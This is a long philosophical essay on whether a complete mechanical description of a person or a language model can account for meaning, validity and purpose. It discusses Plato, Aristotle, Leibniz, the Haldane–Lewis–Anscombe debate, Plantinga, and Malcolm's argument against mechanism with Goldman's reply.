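# Can a complete mechanical description of a system account for the meaning and purpose of what it produces?

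## The question, and what a complete mechanical description contains

We can explain what a person does by describing the physical events in the body that produced the movement, or by giving the person's reason for making it. Philosophers have long disagreed about how these two explanations fit together, and in particular about whether a complete physical explanation would leave anything for the other to explain. The same problem arises for machines that produce sentences and arguments. Plato gives an early statement of the problem about people in *Phaedo*, a dialogue set in prison on the day of Socrates's death.

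In prison, condemned by Athens and having declined to escape, Socrates tells his friends about a disappointment of his youth. He had heard that Anaxagoras, an older philosopher, taught that mind arranges everything, and he expected Anaxagoras's books to explain why it is best for each thing to be as it is, including why the earth is flat or round. Instead, he found explanations in terms of air, ether and water. He compares Anaxagoras to someone who says that Socrates acts from mind, but then explains his sitting in prison by his hard bones, the joints between them and the muscles that bend his legs. Socrates thinks this leaves out the "true cause", which is that the Athenians thought fit to condemn him and he thought it better to stay and accept the sentence. He could not carry out his purposes without bones and muscles, but he regards them as a condition of his staying, not its cause.

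He argues for this by pointing out that the same bones and muscles would long ago have been in Megara or Boeotia if he had thought it better to flee. The argument works well against an explanation that covers only his bones and muscles, but less well against a complete one. Socrates says he once wondered whether the brain gives rise to perception, memory and opinion, and a description that included his brain would presumably differ between a Socrates who had decided to stay and one who had decided to run. So the argument shows that some physical facts about Socrates do not explain his staying, but not that all of them together would fail to. The other half of his complaint still holds, because a list of physical events, however long, has no entry for his judgement that staying was better, which could have been right or wrong. An explanation that, like his, cites what an agent wanted, intended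 or aimed at is a *purposive explanation*.

### An example

A simpler case than Socrates is a teacher who writes on a sheet of paper: "All whales are mammals. Moby is a whale. So Moby is a mammal." She wants to show her class what a good argument looks like.

A *complete mechanical description* of this episode is an account of every physical state and step, with the laws linking them, that contains no word for meaning, reason or purpose. Such words are excluded because writing "she remembered that whales are mammals" into the description would assume an answer to the question. The description would begin at some moment before she picked up the pen, with the physical state of every particle in her body, the pen and the paper. It would follow the electrical and chemical changes in her brain, the signals along the nerves of her arm, the contractions of her finger muscles and the flow of ink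 into the paper, and it would end with a map of where the ink dried. Nobody has such a description of anything as large as a hand, and perhaps nobody ever will, but the philosophical question is what we would know if we had one.

The description leaves out several things a reader of the sheet would ordinarily want to know, beginning with what the marks mean. The *content* of a sentence or thought is what it means, which is why it can be true or false. The second sentence on the sheet has the content that Moby is a whale, and is false if Moby is a goldfish. A French speaker could write a sentence with the same content using quite different marks.

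The description also doesn't include whether the conclusion follows. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The teacher's argument is valid, and it would still be valid if Moby were a goldfish, because validity doesn't depend on whether the premises or conclusion are true. Suppose a pupil miscopies it as "All whales are mammals. Moby is a mammal. So Moby is a whale." That argument is invalid, since Moby might be a dog. But the pupil's hand followed the same physical laws as the teacher's, so the two mechanical descriptions would look much alike, and neither would include the fact that the pupil's argument is invalid.

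Finally, the description leaves out the teacher's purpose in writing the sentences. She wanted to illustrate a form of argument, but someone else might write the same words to persuade a child who thinks whales are fish, or to try out a pen.

A *ground* is a consideration that supports a conclusion, as distinct from an event that causes someone to believe it. Given the first premise, the fact that Moby is a whale is a ground for thinking that Moby is a mammal. The teacher's coming to believe that Moby is a whale is an event that may cause her to believe the conclusion. Grounds and causes are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. But suppose a man believes that Moby is a mammal only because a hypnotist told him so. There are good grounds for his belief, but they play no part in why he holds it.

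The writer could also be a *language model*, a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A neural network is a very large set of simple arithmetical operations, with adjustable numbers that are set during training. The model writes by predicting one piece of text, adding it to the text so far and repeating the process. If the teacher asks it for an example of a valid argument, it may well print the three sentences about Moby. The mechanical description would then cover voltages and switches in computer chips. Engineers with access to the network can get close to a complete record, because they can save the numbers it computes on the way to each word, although strictly, calling a voltage a number is already an interpretation. Even with such a record, one can still ask what the marks mean, whether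 the conclusion follows and what the sentences are for.

### Three senses of "account for"

Whether the description can still account for these things depends on what "account for" means, and people use the phrase in at least three senses.

In the least demanding sense, to account for the sheet is to predict, from an earlier physical state and the laws, which marks will appear on it. If the laws are deterministic, this is possible in principle. If some steps happen by chance, the earlier state and the laws give only the probabilities, and the full description records what actually happened.

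In a second sense, to account for meaning and purpose is to fix them. Philosophers say that one set of facts *supervenes* on another when the first cannot differ unless the second also differs. Let P(w) stand for all the physical facts about a possible situation w, and M(w) for all the facts about meaning and purpose in it. Meaning and purpose supervene on the physical facts if, for any two possible situations,

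P(w₁) = P(w₂) implies M(w₁) = M(w₂).

The implication does not hold in reverse, since the teacher could have made the same argument for the same purpose in chalk. The formula also leaves open whether anyone could work out M from P, and whether M is just P under another name.

The third sense is ordinary explanation, and a person who has it understands why the teacher wrote what she wrote.

A description can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. Given the initial state, deterministic laws and enough computing power, a physicist who knows no English could draw the teacher's marks an hour before she made them without knowing that they were about whales. He might later learn English, perhaps even from physical records of how English speakers behave, but that would take work beyond the prediction. Conversely, "she wanted an example for her class" explains the sheet to any colleague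 but predicts almost nothing about the shape of the letters. Similarly, Socrates's judgement that he ought to stay explains why he is in prison and not in Boeotia, but it doesn't explain the angle of his knees, which his bones and muscles do.

A description can also fix a fact without explaining it. A printed photograph consists of dots, and their positions and shades fix whether it shows a face, but someone who reads out the coordinates one by one may never notice the face. If meaning relates to particles roughly as the face relates to the dots, then meaning supervenes on the physical facts, but a complete mechanical description may still be useless to someone who wants to understand what something means.

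Popular arguments against mechanism often conflate these senses. The blog essay *Final Cause, or, Hammers and Letters in a Lifeless Universe* observes that a page's message will not emerge as one describes the position of more and more dots of ink. It also gives the example of a man on trial who answers "Why was the victim shot?" first with nerves, trigger and gunpowder, and then with jealousy and an intention to kill. The first answer fits murder and self-defence equally well, so the jury needs the second. Both points are plausible as claims about understanding. But the essay uses them to argue that part of reality lies beyond physical description. That is a claim about what the physical facts fix, and it would need a separate argument.

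### The system and its surroundings

The description's scope also matters. A description of the system alone would cover only the teacher, her pen and her paper during the minute or so of writing. A wider one would also cover the classroom, whales and the history of English speakers using the word "whale", all still in physical terms.

The same essay has a thought experiment that brings out the difference. In a universe without life, an explosion happens to splash something like ink onto something like paper, in exactly the shapes of a letter that a handyman in Minnesota once wrote to the maker of his hammer. The essay's author holds that the accidental sheet is not a letter and means nothing, because no one wrote it and no language exists there. That seems right, or at least many philosophers would accept it. He makes a parallel claim about an accidental duplicate of the hammer: since the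 two objects match in every material respect, the difference between a tool and a mere object is not an empirical fact. This goes too far. The objects match, but their histories do not, and a workman shaping a hammer or a hand moving across a page is as physical an event as an explosion. What the example threatens is the claim that meaning supervenes on the sheet alone. The claim that it supervenes on the sheet together with its surroundings and history is untouched. (*Externalism*, the view that content depends partly on a system's surroundings and history, applies a similar thought to what goes on in people's heads.)

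The two descriptions differ especially widely for a language model. The narrow one covers some chips for a few seconds, while the wide one includes the people who wrote the training text, the developers who decided what to train the system to do, and the teacher who asked for an example. Finding no purpose in the chips does not by itself show that the sentences lack one, since the purpose might be the teacher's.

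### Aristotle's causes and Leibniz's two orders

Socrates counts only the reasons as a cause and treats the bones as a condition. Aristotle, in *Physics*, counts both as causes. He holds that we know a thing only when we grasp the "why" of it, and he distinguishes four kinds of cause. Two are a thing's matter, such as the bronze of a statue, and its form. The *efficient cause* is the source of a change, as a father is of his child. The *final cause* is the end for which something happens. If someone asks why a man is walking about, we reply "to be healthy" and think that we have given the cause. One thing can have several causes at once, and two things can cause each other in different ways. Hard work, for example, is the efficient cause of fitness, which is the final cause of the hard work.

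A final cause in this sense need not be anyone's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* stresses that each step in casting a bronze is for the sake of the statue, and that one can say so without mentioning the caster's beliefs or desires. Aristotle explains animals in the same way. Front teeth grow sharp for biting, and back teeth grow broad for chewing. He answers an opponent who calls this useful arrangement a coincidence, like rain that happens to help the corn, by arguing that coincidence cannot explain something so regular. The encyclopedia notes that this argument supports final causes as the best explanation but does not prove that they exist. Aristotle's account does show that *teleological explanation*, any explanation of something by what it is for or tends to bring about, is a wider category than purposive explanation.

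Aristotle also applies double explanation to the mind. In *De Anima* (reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology), he says that a physicist would define anger as a boiling of the blood around the heart, while a dialectician would define it as a desire to return pain for pain. The idea that both might be defining a single state has outlasted the physiology.

Leibniz, who admired the *Phaedo* passage enough to translate it, went further by holding that everything in physical nature can be explained completely by efficient causes and also completely by final causes, and that neither explanation interferes with the other. In *Leibniz's Two Realms Revisited*, McDonough (2008) traces this view to Leibniz's work on optics, where the simplest case is a ray of light reflected from a lamp to an eye by a flat mirror.

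For the explanation by efficient causes, Leibniz splits the ray's motion into a part along the mirror and a part towards it. The impact dents the surface slightly, and the surface springs back and reverses the second part. The first part continues unchanged, so the ray leaves at the angle at which it arrived. For the explanation by final causes, he supposes that the light takes the shortest available path. In modern notation, let the lamp be at height a above the mirror and the eye at height b, with a horizontal distance d between them. A ray that strikes the mirror at a distance x from the point below the lamp travels

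L(x) = √(a² + x²) + √(b² + (d − x)²).

This is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means where

x / √(a² + x²) = (d − x) / √(b² + (d − x)²).

The two sides of the equation are the sines of the angles at which the ray arrives and leaves, measured from the perpendicular, so the angles are equal. If the lamp and the eye are each 3 feet above the mirror and 8 feet apart, the ray strikes the mirror midway between them and travels 10 feet. A path through the point directly below the lamp would be about 11.5 feet long.

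McDonough points out that later physics supported the method. Physicists now routinely solve problems with "variational principles", which developed from the shortest-path rule, and get the same results as they do from ordinary laws. He also asks which set of laws makes the light go where it goes if either would suffice alone. He thinks this problem is most pressing for those who regard laws as extra ingredients of the world that force events to happen.

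So two complete explanations of the same event can both be correct in at least one kind of case. But this case is favourable, because geometry lets us derive the equal angles from the shortest path and vice versa, whereas nobody knows how to derive "she wanted an example for her class" from the state of the teacher's neurons. Leibniz's contemporaries agreed that the shortest-path rule was teleological, but a modern reader may doubt that light aims at anything. His wider reasons for expecting the two orders to agree are also hard to adopt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz*, he denied that substances really act on one another at the most basic level, and relied on a "preestablished harmony" instead.

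### The main answers

Philosophers who have considered cases like the teacher's give four main answers. Some hold that mechanism excludes purpose, so a complete physical explanation of her hand movements rules out explaining them by what she wanted. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm gave a well-known argument of this kind. Others hold that purpose reduces to mechanism, because her wanting an example is itself a physical state, perhaps one with the right sort of history, and a full enough description already includes it under another name. Those closer to Aristotle and Leibniz hold that both explanations are true. Finally, some hold that purposive explanation is irreducible, so no physical description, however broad, could replace it. The last two answers are compatible. One can also answer differently for different senses of "account for", and say, for instance, that the physical facts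 determine what the teacher meant although nobody could understand her by reading a list of them.

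## Whether a mechanical account of reasoning undermines itself

Suppose a scientist had a complete mechanical description of the teacher's brain and claimed that it fully explained why she believes that Moby is a mammal. Several writers have argued that nobody could rationally accept such a claim about all human reasoning. They say that anyone who accepted it would have done so by reasoning, yet the claim removes every ground for trusting reasoning. If these writers are right, we can reject a purely mechanical account of thought without studying the brain.

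### Haldane and Lewis

In *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper traces the argument back at least to Epicurus. Epicurus said that a man who thinks everything happens by necessity cannot criticise someone who denies it, since by his own account the denial also happens by necessity. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a modern version in his book *Possible Worlds* (1927). He wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his mental processes, he would have no reason to think his beliefs true, and so no reason to think that his brain was made of atoms. In 1932 he put it more briefly, writing that if materialism were true, his opinions would obey "the laws of chemistry, not of logic". This assumes that opinions cannot obey both, which is not obvious, because the laws of chemistry describe what happens and the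 laws of logic describe which conclusions follow from which premises.

Haldane soon gave the argument up. In his 1940 essay "Why I Am a Materialist" (reprinted in *Science and Life*, 1968), he recalls asking what guarantee he had that his thoughts were logical if they depended on chemical processes. The worry had led him, rather reluctantly, to think that mind comes before matter. He credits Engels, Lenin and fifteen years of scientific research with changing his mind. The research he describes is mostly about perception. For example, nerve impulses become more frequent as pressure on the skin increases, so events in the brain could copy some features of the outside world. This may help explain how a brain represents things, but it does little to answer his question about logic. Popper reports that Haldane formally retracted the argument in a 1954 paper, "I Repent an Error".

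By then C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, had made a more careful version famous in *Miracles* (1947). Lewis attacks what he calls naturalism, the view that nothing exists except nature, a single interlocking system in which every event happens because of other events. He quotes Haldane with approval but prefers not to talk about atoms. They trouble him because they would compel him to think in a certain way without any argument, not because they are material. His argument runs roughly as follows.

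1. Everything we know beyond our immediate sensations, we know by inference.
2. A theory that made it impossible to trust inference would therefore destroy its own credentials, since people reached it by inference.
3. No thought is "valid" if irrational causes can fully explain it.
4. What holds of each thought holds of human reasoning as a whole.
5. If naturalism is true, every thought is the product of a system that is not rational.
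6. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid, including the thoughts that led anyone to naturalism.

Lewis applies "valid" here to thoughts, and seems to mean that they give real insight into how things are. In logic, the word usually describes arguments.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Lewis calls a rule. He supports it with the example of two men who think a dog is dangerous. One has often seen the dog muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. The other was bitten by a black dog as a child and has feared black dogs ever since. Each history explains the man's belief, but the second also discredits it. Similarly, we don't look for the snakes that a man reports during delirium tremens, and we worry less about a friend's gloomy view of Europe once we learn that he has a bad liver. Lewis adds that Marxists and Freudians rely on the same rule whenever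 they dismiss an opinion by exposing its hidden causes.

The step from each thought to all thought is reasonable if the rule has no exceptions. But the evidence for the rule comes from cases where we contrast a bad way of forming beliefs with a good one, and the conclusion implies that there are no good ways. Because these cases depend on that contrast, it is doubtful that they could support a rule that eliminates it.

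### Anscombe's reply

Elizabeth Anscombe, then a young philosopher studying with Wittgenstein, criticised the chapter at the Oxford Socratic Club on 2 February 1948, with Lewis present. According to *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011), she agreed with Lewis that naturalism was untenable but thought his argument against it was faulty.

She objected first that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. A childhood terror of black dogs is an irrational cause because it produces the same belief whether or not the dog is dangerous. An electrical change in a nerve is non-rational because it neither follows reasons nor defies them. We should doubt a belief when we know that its particular cause tends to produce unreasonable beliefs. The blog essay *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013) adds that we know this about Lewis's examples only because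 we have observed such causes misleading people. Nobody has observed that nerve cells in general mislead people. The man who noticed the muzzle has nerve cells too, so they can't be what is wrong with the other man's belief.

Her second objection concerned the word "valid". She asked what Lewis could mean by it beyond what he would point to in explaining the difference between valid and invalid reasoning. If we learn the word through that contrast, asking whether reasoning in general is valid seems to mean asking about "the validity of *valid* reasoning". This is not a conclusive reply to sceptics in general, since people once taught their children the word "witch" by pointing at women in the village, and none of those women were witches. But the objection is much stronger for deductive arguments, because we can check them.

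In the teacher's argument, W is the set of whales, M is the set of mammals and m is Moby. Her premises are that W ⊆ M (everything in W is also in M) and m ∈ W (Moby is in W). It follows that m ∈ M. The pupil's miscopied version goes from m ∈ M to m ∈ W, which doesn't follow, since Moby might be a dog. This check doesn't depend on who wrote either sheet, or how. The teacher's argument would be valid even if a parrot had recited it. So learning that the teacher's brain was entirely mechanical would give us no reason to mark her argument differently. Whoever does the checking must trust his own reasoning, but that is so whatever brains are like. Lewis himself insists that every argument about reasoning, for or against, has to take reasoning for granted.

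Anscombe's third and most important point was that a person's grounds for a belief and its causes are answers to different questions. If someone asks the teacher why she thinks Moby is a mammal, she will cite her premises. A neurologist who described her brain would be answering a different question, and his answer could be complete without making hers false or unnecessary. Ebadi and Emdadi Masuleh, in *Critical Reread of a Debate*, say that Lewis failed to distinguish between types of "full" explanation. He had assumed that once causes fully explain a belief, grounds have nothing left to explain.

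Lewis accepted some of this at once. In a note printed with Anscombe's paper, he admitted that "valid" was a bad word for what he meant and that "veridical" (truth-telling) would have been better.

But if grounds are completely separate from causes, it is hard to say how the teacher differs from the man who got his belief about Moby from a hypnotist. He might recite good grounds for the belief if asked. She has the same belief and the same grounds, yet she seems to be reasoning and he doesn't. The natural way to describe the difference is that the grounds played a part in her coming to believe it, but a complete separation rules that out.

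### The 1960 version

Lewis rewrote the chapter in 1959 for a paperback published in 1960. Smilde's comparison shows that Lewis kept the first six paragraphs and replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones. He also changed "irrational" to "non-rational" and the title from "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist" to "The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism".

Lewis's new argument starts from two senses of "because". In "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", the word introduces a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", it introduces a ground, since lying in bed didn't make him ill but is our reason for thinking he is. A train of thought has value only if each step follows from its grounds. But each step is also an event, so it must have a cause. If a chain of causes stretching back to the beginning of time was going to produce a belief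 anyway, Lewis asks, how could a lack of grounds have prevented it?

Lewis rejects the answer that one thought can cause another simply by being a ground for it. If that were so, nobody could think "This is glass" without at once drawing every conclusion that follows from it, and in fact we often draw none. He proposes instead that one thought causes another by being *seen to be* a ground for it. Seeing, in this sense, is knowledge, and he holds that what is known must, in a sense, be the only thing that determines the act of knowing it. He compares this with hearing, since a ringing in the ears isn't hearing if a bad cold fully explains it. In the same way, he thinks, an account that fully explains our reasoning without any act of insight implies that there is no reasoning, and naturalism can offer only accounts of that kind.

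Smilde describes the change in Lewis's argument using a distinction from the philosopher Victor Reppert. In 1947 Lewis argued that naturalism leads to scepticism about all thought. In 1960 he took it as agreed that people reach truths by inference, and asked which view of the world can explain this. This is a better argument, because a naturalist can no longer dismiss it by pointing out that reasoning obviously works.

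When Anscombe reprinted her paper in 1981, she too wrote that Lewis had better recognised the depth of the problem in his new version, though she still found much to criticise. She complained that he never explored his central idea, an act of knowing determined only by its object. She also thought that nobody had yet answered his question about "the connection between grounds and the actual occurrence of the belief". In a later talk, which Gregory Bassham summarises in a review quoted in Reppert's *Anscombe's commentary on her exchange with Lewis* (2017), she still treated causal determination as a red herring. She observed that printing machinery determines every word in a book, yet nobody doubts its contents for that reason. The comparison shows that a mechanical last stage is harmless, but not that a wholly mechanical process would be, because we trust the book on account of the author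 who wrote it before the machinery started.

### Reasons as causes, and calculating machines

Lewis's comparison with hearing helps his opponents more than he realised. Hearing a bell has a good physical explanation, which runs from the bell through the air to the ear and the brain. Ringing in the ears has physical causes too, but it doesn't count as hearing a bell because no bell is among them. Reasoning, however, seems to have nothing that corresponds to the bell, since the validity of the teacher's argument isn't an object in the room and doesn't send out waves.

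The form of an argument, however, can affect a brain. Suppose we give the teacher a hundred short arguments, some of the form "All A are B, x is A, so x is B" and others of the form "All A are B, x is B, so x is A". If she understands them and is paying attention, she will accept the first kind and reject the second, whether they concern whales or creatures she has never heard of. The two kinds arrange their words differently, so they start different processes in her eyes and brain. This at least partly answers Lewis's question about how a lack of grounds could prevent a belief. In the pupil's version the grounds are missing, and so is the arrangement of words that would have led her to the conclusion. The hypnotist's victim would fail the same test if he accepted whatever conclusion the hypnotist had suggested.

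Reppert similarly finds Anscombe's separation of justification from causation implausibly strong, and notes that most naturalists now follow Donald Davidson, who argued that a person's reasons can cause his actions. On this view, the teacher's beliefs about whales and about Moby are brain states that together cause her to believe the conclusion. Lewis came close to saying this, since he also thought that one thought could cause another. He and the naturalist disagree about whether "seeing that it follows" could itself be a physical process.

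Inference requires more than premises causing a conclusion, though. Lewis mentions that thinking of parsnips makes him think of his first school, which is causation by association, not inference. A nervous pupil might believe both premises about Moby, become flustered at the thought of whales, and accept the next sentence he hears, which happens to be that Moby is a mammal. His premises caused his conclusion, but he didn't infer it. So anyone who says reasons are causes must say which kind of causation counts as inference. A disposition to accept valid forms and reject invalid ones is plausibly part of the answer, because the flustered pupil would have accepted any sentence.

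Calculating machines give a simpler test of Lewis's claims. He says that a conclusion could be true only by a fluke unless it follows from a ground, and that grounds play no part when a chain of merely non-rational causes produces the conclusion. If someone sets an old desk calculator with toothed wheels to multiply 9 by 7, it will show 63, and the shapes and movements of the wheels explain this completely. The answer is not a fluke, because the machine would have shown 56 if it had been set to multiply 8 by 7. So an entirely mechanical process can reach right answers reliably because its parts correspond to the steps of a correct method.

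In a passage quoted in the blog post *popper contra computationalism* (2012), Popper replies that whatever makes a computer or a brain work to the standards of logic is "not a purely physical property". A calculator with a worn gear tooth obeys the laws of physics just as a sound one does, so we need a standard from arithmetic to call it faulty. A defender of Lewis could add that the calculator is reliable because people who understood arithmetic designed it. Both points seem right, but neither restores the original argument. The designers explain why the wheels are shaped as they are, but they don't correct each answer, and the machine gets from 9 and 7 to 63 by physical processes alone.

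Still, hardly anyone would say that the calculator sees that the answer must be 63. Lewis would probably compare it to the man in his chapter who has so often found fire where he saw smoke that he now expects it. That man has a useful habit, but he makes a genuine inference only when he has found out what smoke is and why it comes from fire. The teacher can explain why the conclusion about Moby has to follow, and can apply the explanation to a new case, but Lewis gives no argument that a more complicated mechanism couldn't do these things too. If by "seeing" he means something beyond all such abilities, perhaps a conscious grasp of necessity, he needs to say what it contributes to her reaching the conclusion. An immaterial mind would not obviously help, because it too would have thoughts that occur one after another, and we could still ask how a thought's following logically from an earlier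 one makes it occur.

### Popper's physicist and Plantinga's odds

In his 1965 lecture *Of Clouds and Clocks*, Popper argues that if physical determinism is true, a physicist deaf from birth could write all of Mozart's symphonies by studying the state of Mozart's body and predicting where he would put black marks on lined paper. The physicist could even write the scores Mozart would have produced if he had eaten something different for dinner. Popper finds this absurd, and even more clearly absurd when applied to the determinist, whose own arguments would be marks or noises that his physical state made inevitable. (Norman Malcolm later argued on other grounds that nobody can coherently assert mechanism.) The main reply is that the story is strange but not impossible. To make the prediction, the physicist would have to work through everything that happened in Mozart's brain, including whatever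 happened there when Mozart rejected one chord and preferred another. He would be copying Mozart's musical judgement step by step without understanding it, and that doesn't show that the judgement had no effect on the music.

The remaining question is how creatures without a designer could have come to reason well. Lewis considers natural selection in both editions. In 1960 he says that improving an animal's responses could never turn them into insight, just as improving its eyesight could never turn it into knowledge of what light is. He also objects that a naturalist who argues "our inferences are useful, so they must reach truth" is relying on another inference. That would be a serious objection to someone trying to prove from nothing that inference is reliable. But Lewis has already granted that inference reaches truth, and says that nobody can prove this without assuming it, so the naturalist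 only has to explain how it came about. He may use inference in that explanation because everyone has to.

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga replaced Lewis's claim that this is inconceivable with one about probability, beginning with *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). Let R be the claim that our ways of forming beliefs are mostly reliable, N naturalism, and E the claim that we evolved. Plantinga argues that P(R | N & E), the probability of R given N and E, is low or at least unknown, so anyone who accepts both N and E has reason to doubt all his beliefs, including N and E. Selection favours useful behaviour, and false beliefs can produce it. A prehistoric man who wants to pet tigers, but believes the best way is to run away from them, will survive as well as a better-informed neighbour. In a later version Plantinga supposes that each of a thousand independent beliefs has an even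 chance of being true, in which case the chance that at least 750 are true is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸. The usual reply is that beliefs are not independent. The man's two mistakes about tigers cancel out, but he uses the same beliefs about running and distance when he hunts deer or looks for his children, where they will make him fail. Roughly true beliefs about nearby things work in all these situations without a new coincidence each time. Plantinga answers that a belief may move the body only through its physical properties, in which case selection could not act on whether it was true. His argument therefore depends on the same unsettled question of how content can affect what happens. The usual reply is also weaker for beliefs remote from survival, such as naturalism. For those we have to rely on proofs, measurements and other people's criticism, which we have learned to trust by using them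 where mistakes show up quickly.

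## Whether a complete physical explanation excludes explanation by purposes

Even if a person's reasons are brain states, they might cause her actions only through their physical properties, and then what she wanted would seem to have no bearing on what she did. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Norman Malcolm (1968) argues that a finished science of the brain would have this result. He imagines a theory that gives a sufficient neural cause for every human movement not produced by outside forces. On this view, which he calls mechanism, the body is as complete a causal system as a petrol engine. The theory would explain why a man walked across a room without referring to any desire, aim or intention, such as to open a window.

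### The man on the ladder

Malcolm's main example is a man who climbs a ladder to get back his hat, which the wind has blown onto a roof. The physical explanation of his climb and the explanation by purpose have similar forms.

| | Neural explanation | Purposive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | Any organism with structure S that is in neural state q makes movement m. | Any organism that has goal G, and believes it must do B to reach G, does B. |
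| Particular fact | This man has structure S and was in state q. | This man wanted his hat and believed he must climb the ladder to get it. |
| Conclusion | So he made movement m. | So he climbed the ladder. |

Neither principle is true as it stands, so Malcolm adds to each the words "provided there are no countervailing factors". In the man's case these might include a fear of heights, or a suspicion that someone will take the ladder away while he is on the roof. If we rule out all such factors and he still stays on the ground, Malcolm says, it isn't true that he wanted his hat back. So the purposive principle is true *a priori*, which means that we can know it from the meanings of the words, without observing anyone. The neural principle, however, can only be tested by experiment. If the law is that state q makes the right hand rise, it is still conceivable that the hand stays down after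 we have ruled out broken arms and tied arms.

Malcolm infers that neural laws could not be more basic than purposive principles. He explains "more basic" with an example about hunger. Going without food for long enough makes people hungry, but only because it starves their cells, and starved cells would make them hungry even if they had eaten. The law about cells is therefore more basic, and we can use it to work out when the law about fasting would fail. A principle that is true by virtue of meaning never fails, so it can't depend on another law in this way.

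This seems right about the principle, but the man's wanting his hat could still depend entirely on the state of his brain, even if the connection between wanting and climbing does not. Similarly, it is true a priori that a chess player in checkmate has lost, and no discovery about wood could change that, but whether a particular player has lost depends on where some pieces of wood are standing.

Malcolm's case for a conflict depends on a further argument. Let N be the neural state that is sufficient for the man's movements up the ladder, and let I be his intention to fetch the hat.

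1. N is sufficient for the movements.
2. So he would have moved in exactly the same way without I.
3. If I was a cause of the movements, they would not have happened without it.
4. So I was not a cause of the movements.

Since the neural theory covers every movement, the same goes for every intention anyone has ever had. Malcolm illustrates this with a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric motor opens the door. The motor would have opened the door anyway, so we can't say that the man opened it. Malcolm thinks that if the neural theory is true, the man's neural processes would likewise have moved his hand anyway, so we can't say that his intention moved it.

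He expects mechanists to resist the second step, and considers three ways they could do so. First, they could say that the intention is the neural state, so neither would have occurred without the other. He replies that it makes no sense to look for an intention somewhere in the brain, and that nobody has explained how having an intention and being in a neural state could be a single property. Second, they could say that N causes both the intention and the climb, while the intention does nothing (epiphenomenalism). He replies that this would make it a mere accident of nature that people tend to do what they intend, and would allow a world in which everyone always does what they intend *not* to do. Third, they could define the intention as a pattern of behaviour that includes the climb. He replies that a man can intend to climb and then stop because he thinks he will look ridiculous. The definition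 would have to list such exceptions, but the list would never end, and it would have to mention wants and beliefs.

Malcolm's reply about identity is the weakest of these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* points out that scientists often revise ordinary concepts, so advances in brain research might make it reasonable to assign mental states exact locations and durations, which we don't do now.

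If the four steps are sound, the purposive principles remain true but never apply to anyone. Malcolm considers saying that people do have intentions but that neural causes always prevent those intentions from affecting behaviour. He rejects this because purposes that never affected behaviour would not be purposes. A mechanist must therefore hold that nobody wants, intends or believes anything. *Malcolm's Argument* (Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi) extends the argument to machines. Engineers can give the equivalent of a neural explanation for anything a machine does, so no machine could act on goals of its own. By the same reasoning, people could no longer be said to act on goals of their own once neurophysiologists had fully explained their behaviour.

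### Asserting that mechanism is true

Malcolm draws a second conclusion, about anyone who tries to say that mechanism is true. To assert something, a person must utter a sentence intentionally. Malcolm argues that mechanism rules out intentional activity in general, because the parts of an activity serve the whole. A man painting a wall dips his brush in order to paint, and if nobody ever did one thing in order to do another, nobody could paint a wall intentionally. So if mechanism is true, nobody asserts anything. Writing M for mechanism and A for "someone asserts that M", we have

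A implies not-M, and therefore not both M and A.

A critic might compare this with a man who says "I am unconscious". His saying it shows that it is false, but we don't conclude that he could never be unconscious. Malcolm agrees that the cases are similar, but he argues that they differ in an important way. The man's doctor can truly say that the man is unconscious, whereas nobody could consistently assert that mechanism is true, or even that it *may* be true. Each of us could avoid the inconsistency only by believing that mechanism holds for everyone else.

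Malcolm doesn't claim to have shown that mechanism is false. The formula rules out M and A together but not M alone, and there might have been a universe inhabited only by organisms that the neural theory fully explained. He even thinks scientists ought to be able to confirm the theory, so he calls the result a perhaps insoluble "antinomy", a conflict between two claims that both seem compelling.

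It may seem that he could have gone further. People obviously do assert things, so if assertion is incompatible with mechanism, then mechanism is false and nobody needs the paradox. Malcolm holds back because some philosophers would call it dogmatic to settle a scientific question like this. But the short refutation and the paradox both depend on the claim that a complete neural explanation leaves no room for a purposive one, and the paradox gives no new support for that claim. A mechanist who rejects it can assert mechanism intentionally, and on good grounds. (Malcolm also argues that a mechanist could have no rational grounds, which was Lewis's conclusion too, but he reaches it by way of purposes.)

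In a postscript Malcolm admits that he is not entirely convinced himself and doesn't believe he has proved the two explanations incompatible. But he is sure that sounds tend to stop seeming like speech to him when he imagines nerves causing them, especially if he imagines a technician at the controls. He wonders whether some misleading picture is responsible, and hopes his paper will provoke a convincing defence of the other side.

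### Goldman's reply

Alvin Goldman, another American philosopher, offered one in 1969. He grants the third step, that an intention causes behaviour only if the behaviour would not have happened without it (leaving aside cases where two separate causes are each enough). But he denies that the second step follows from the first.

The same inference fails in simpler cases. Holding four aces is sufficient to win a certain hand of poker. It doesn't follow that the player would have won without the ace of spades, because without it he would not have held four aces. Goldman makes a similar point about the ladder. Suppose it is a law of nature that people are in state N exactly when they have intention I. Then without the intention, the man would not have been in N, the state that was sufficient to cause his movements. So N can suffice for the movements while I remains necessary for them. Malcolm's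 second step needs the assumption that N would still have been there without I, and nothing in the neural theory supports this.

The comparison with the door fails for the same reason. The motor would have opened the door even if the man had kept his hands in his pockets, but if he hadn't wanted the hat, certain crucial events in his nerves would not have occurred and he would not have climbed the ladder. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* describes a competing cause as one that could intelligibly have produced the effect instead of its actual cause. The motor competes with the man's hand in this sense, but the essay holds that his intention does not compete with his neurons, because it belongs to another level of explanation.

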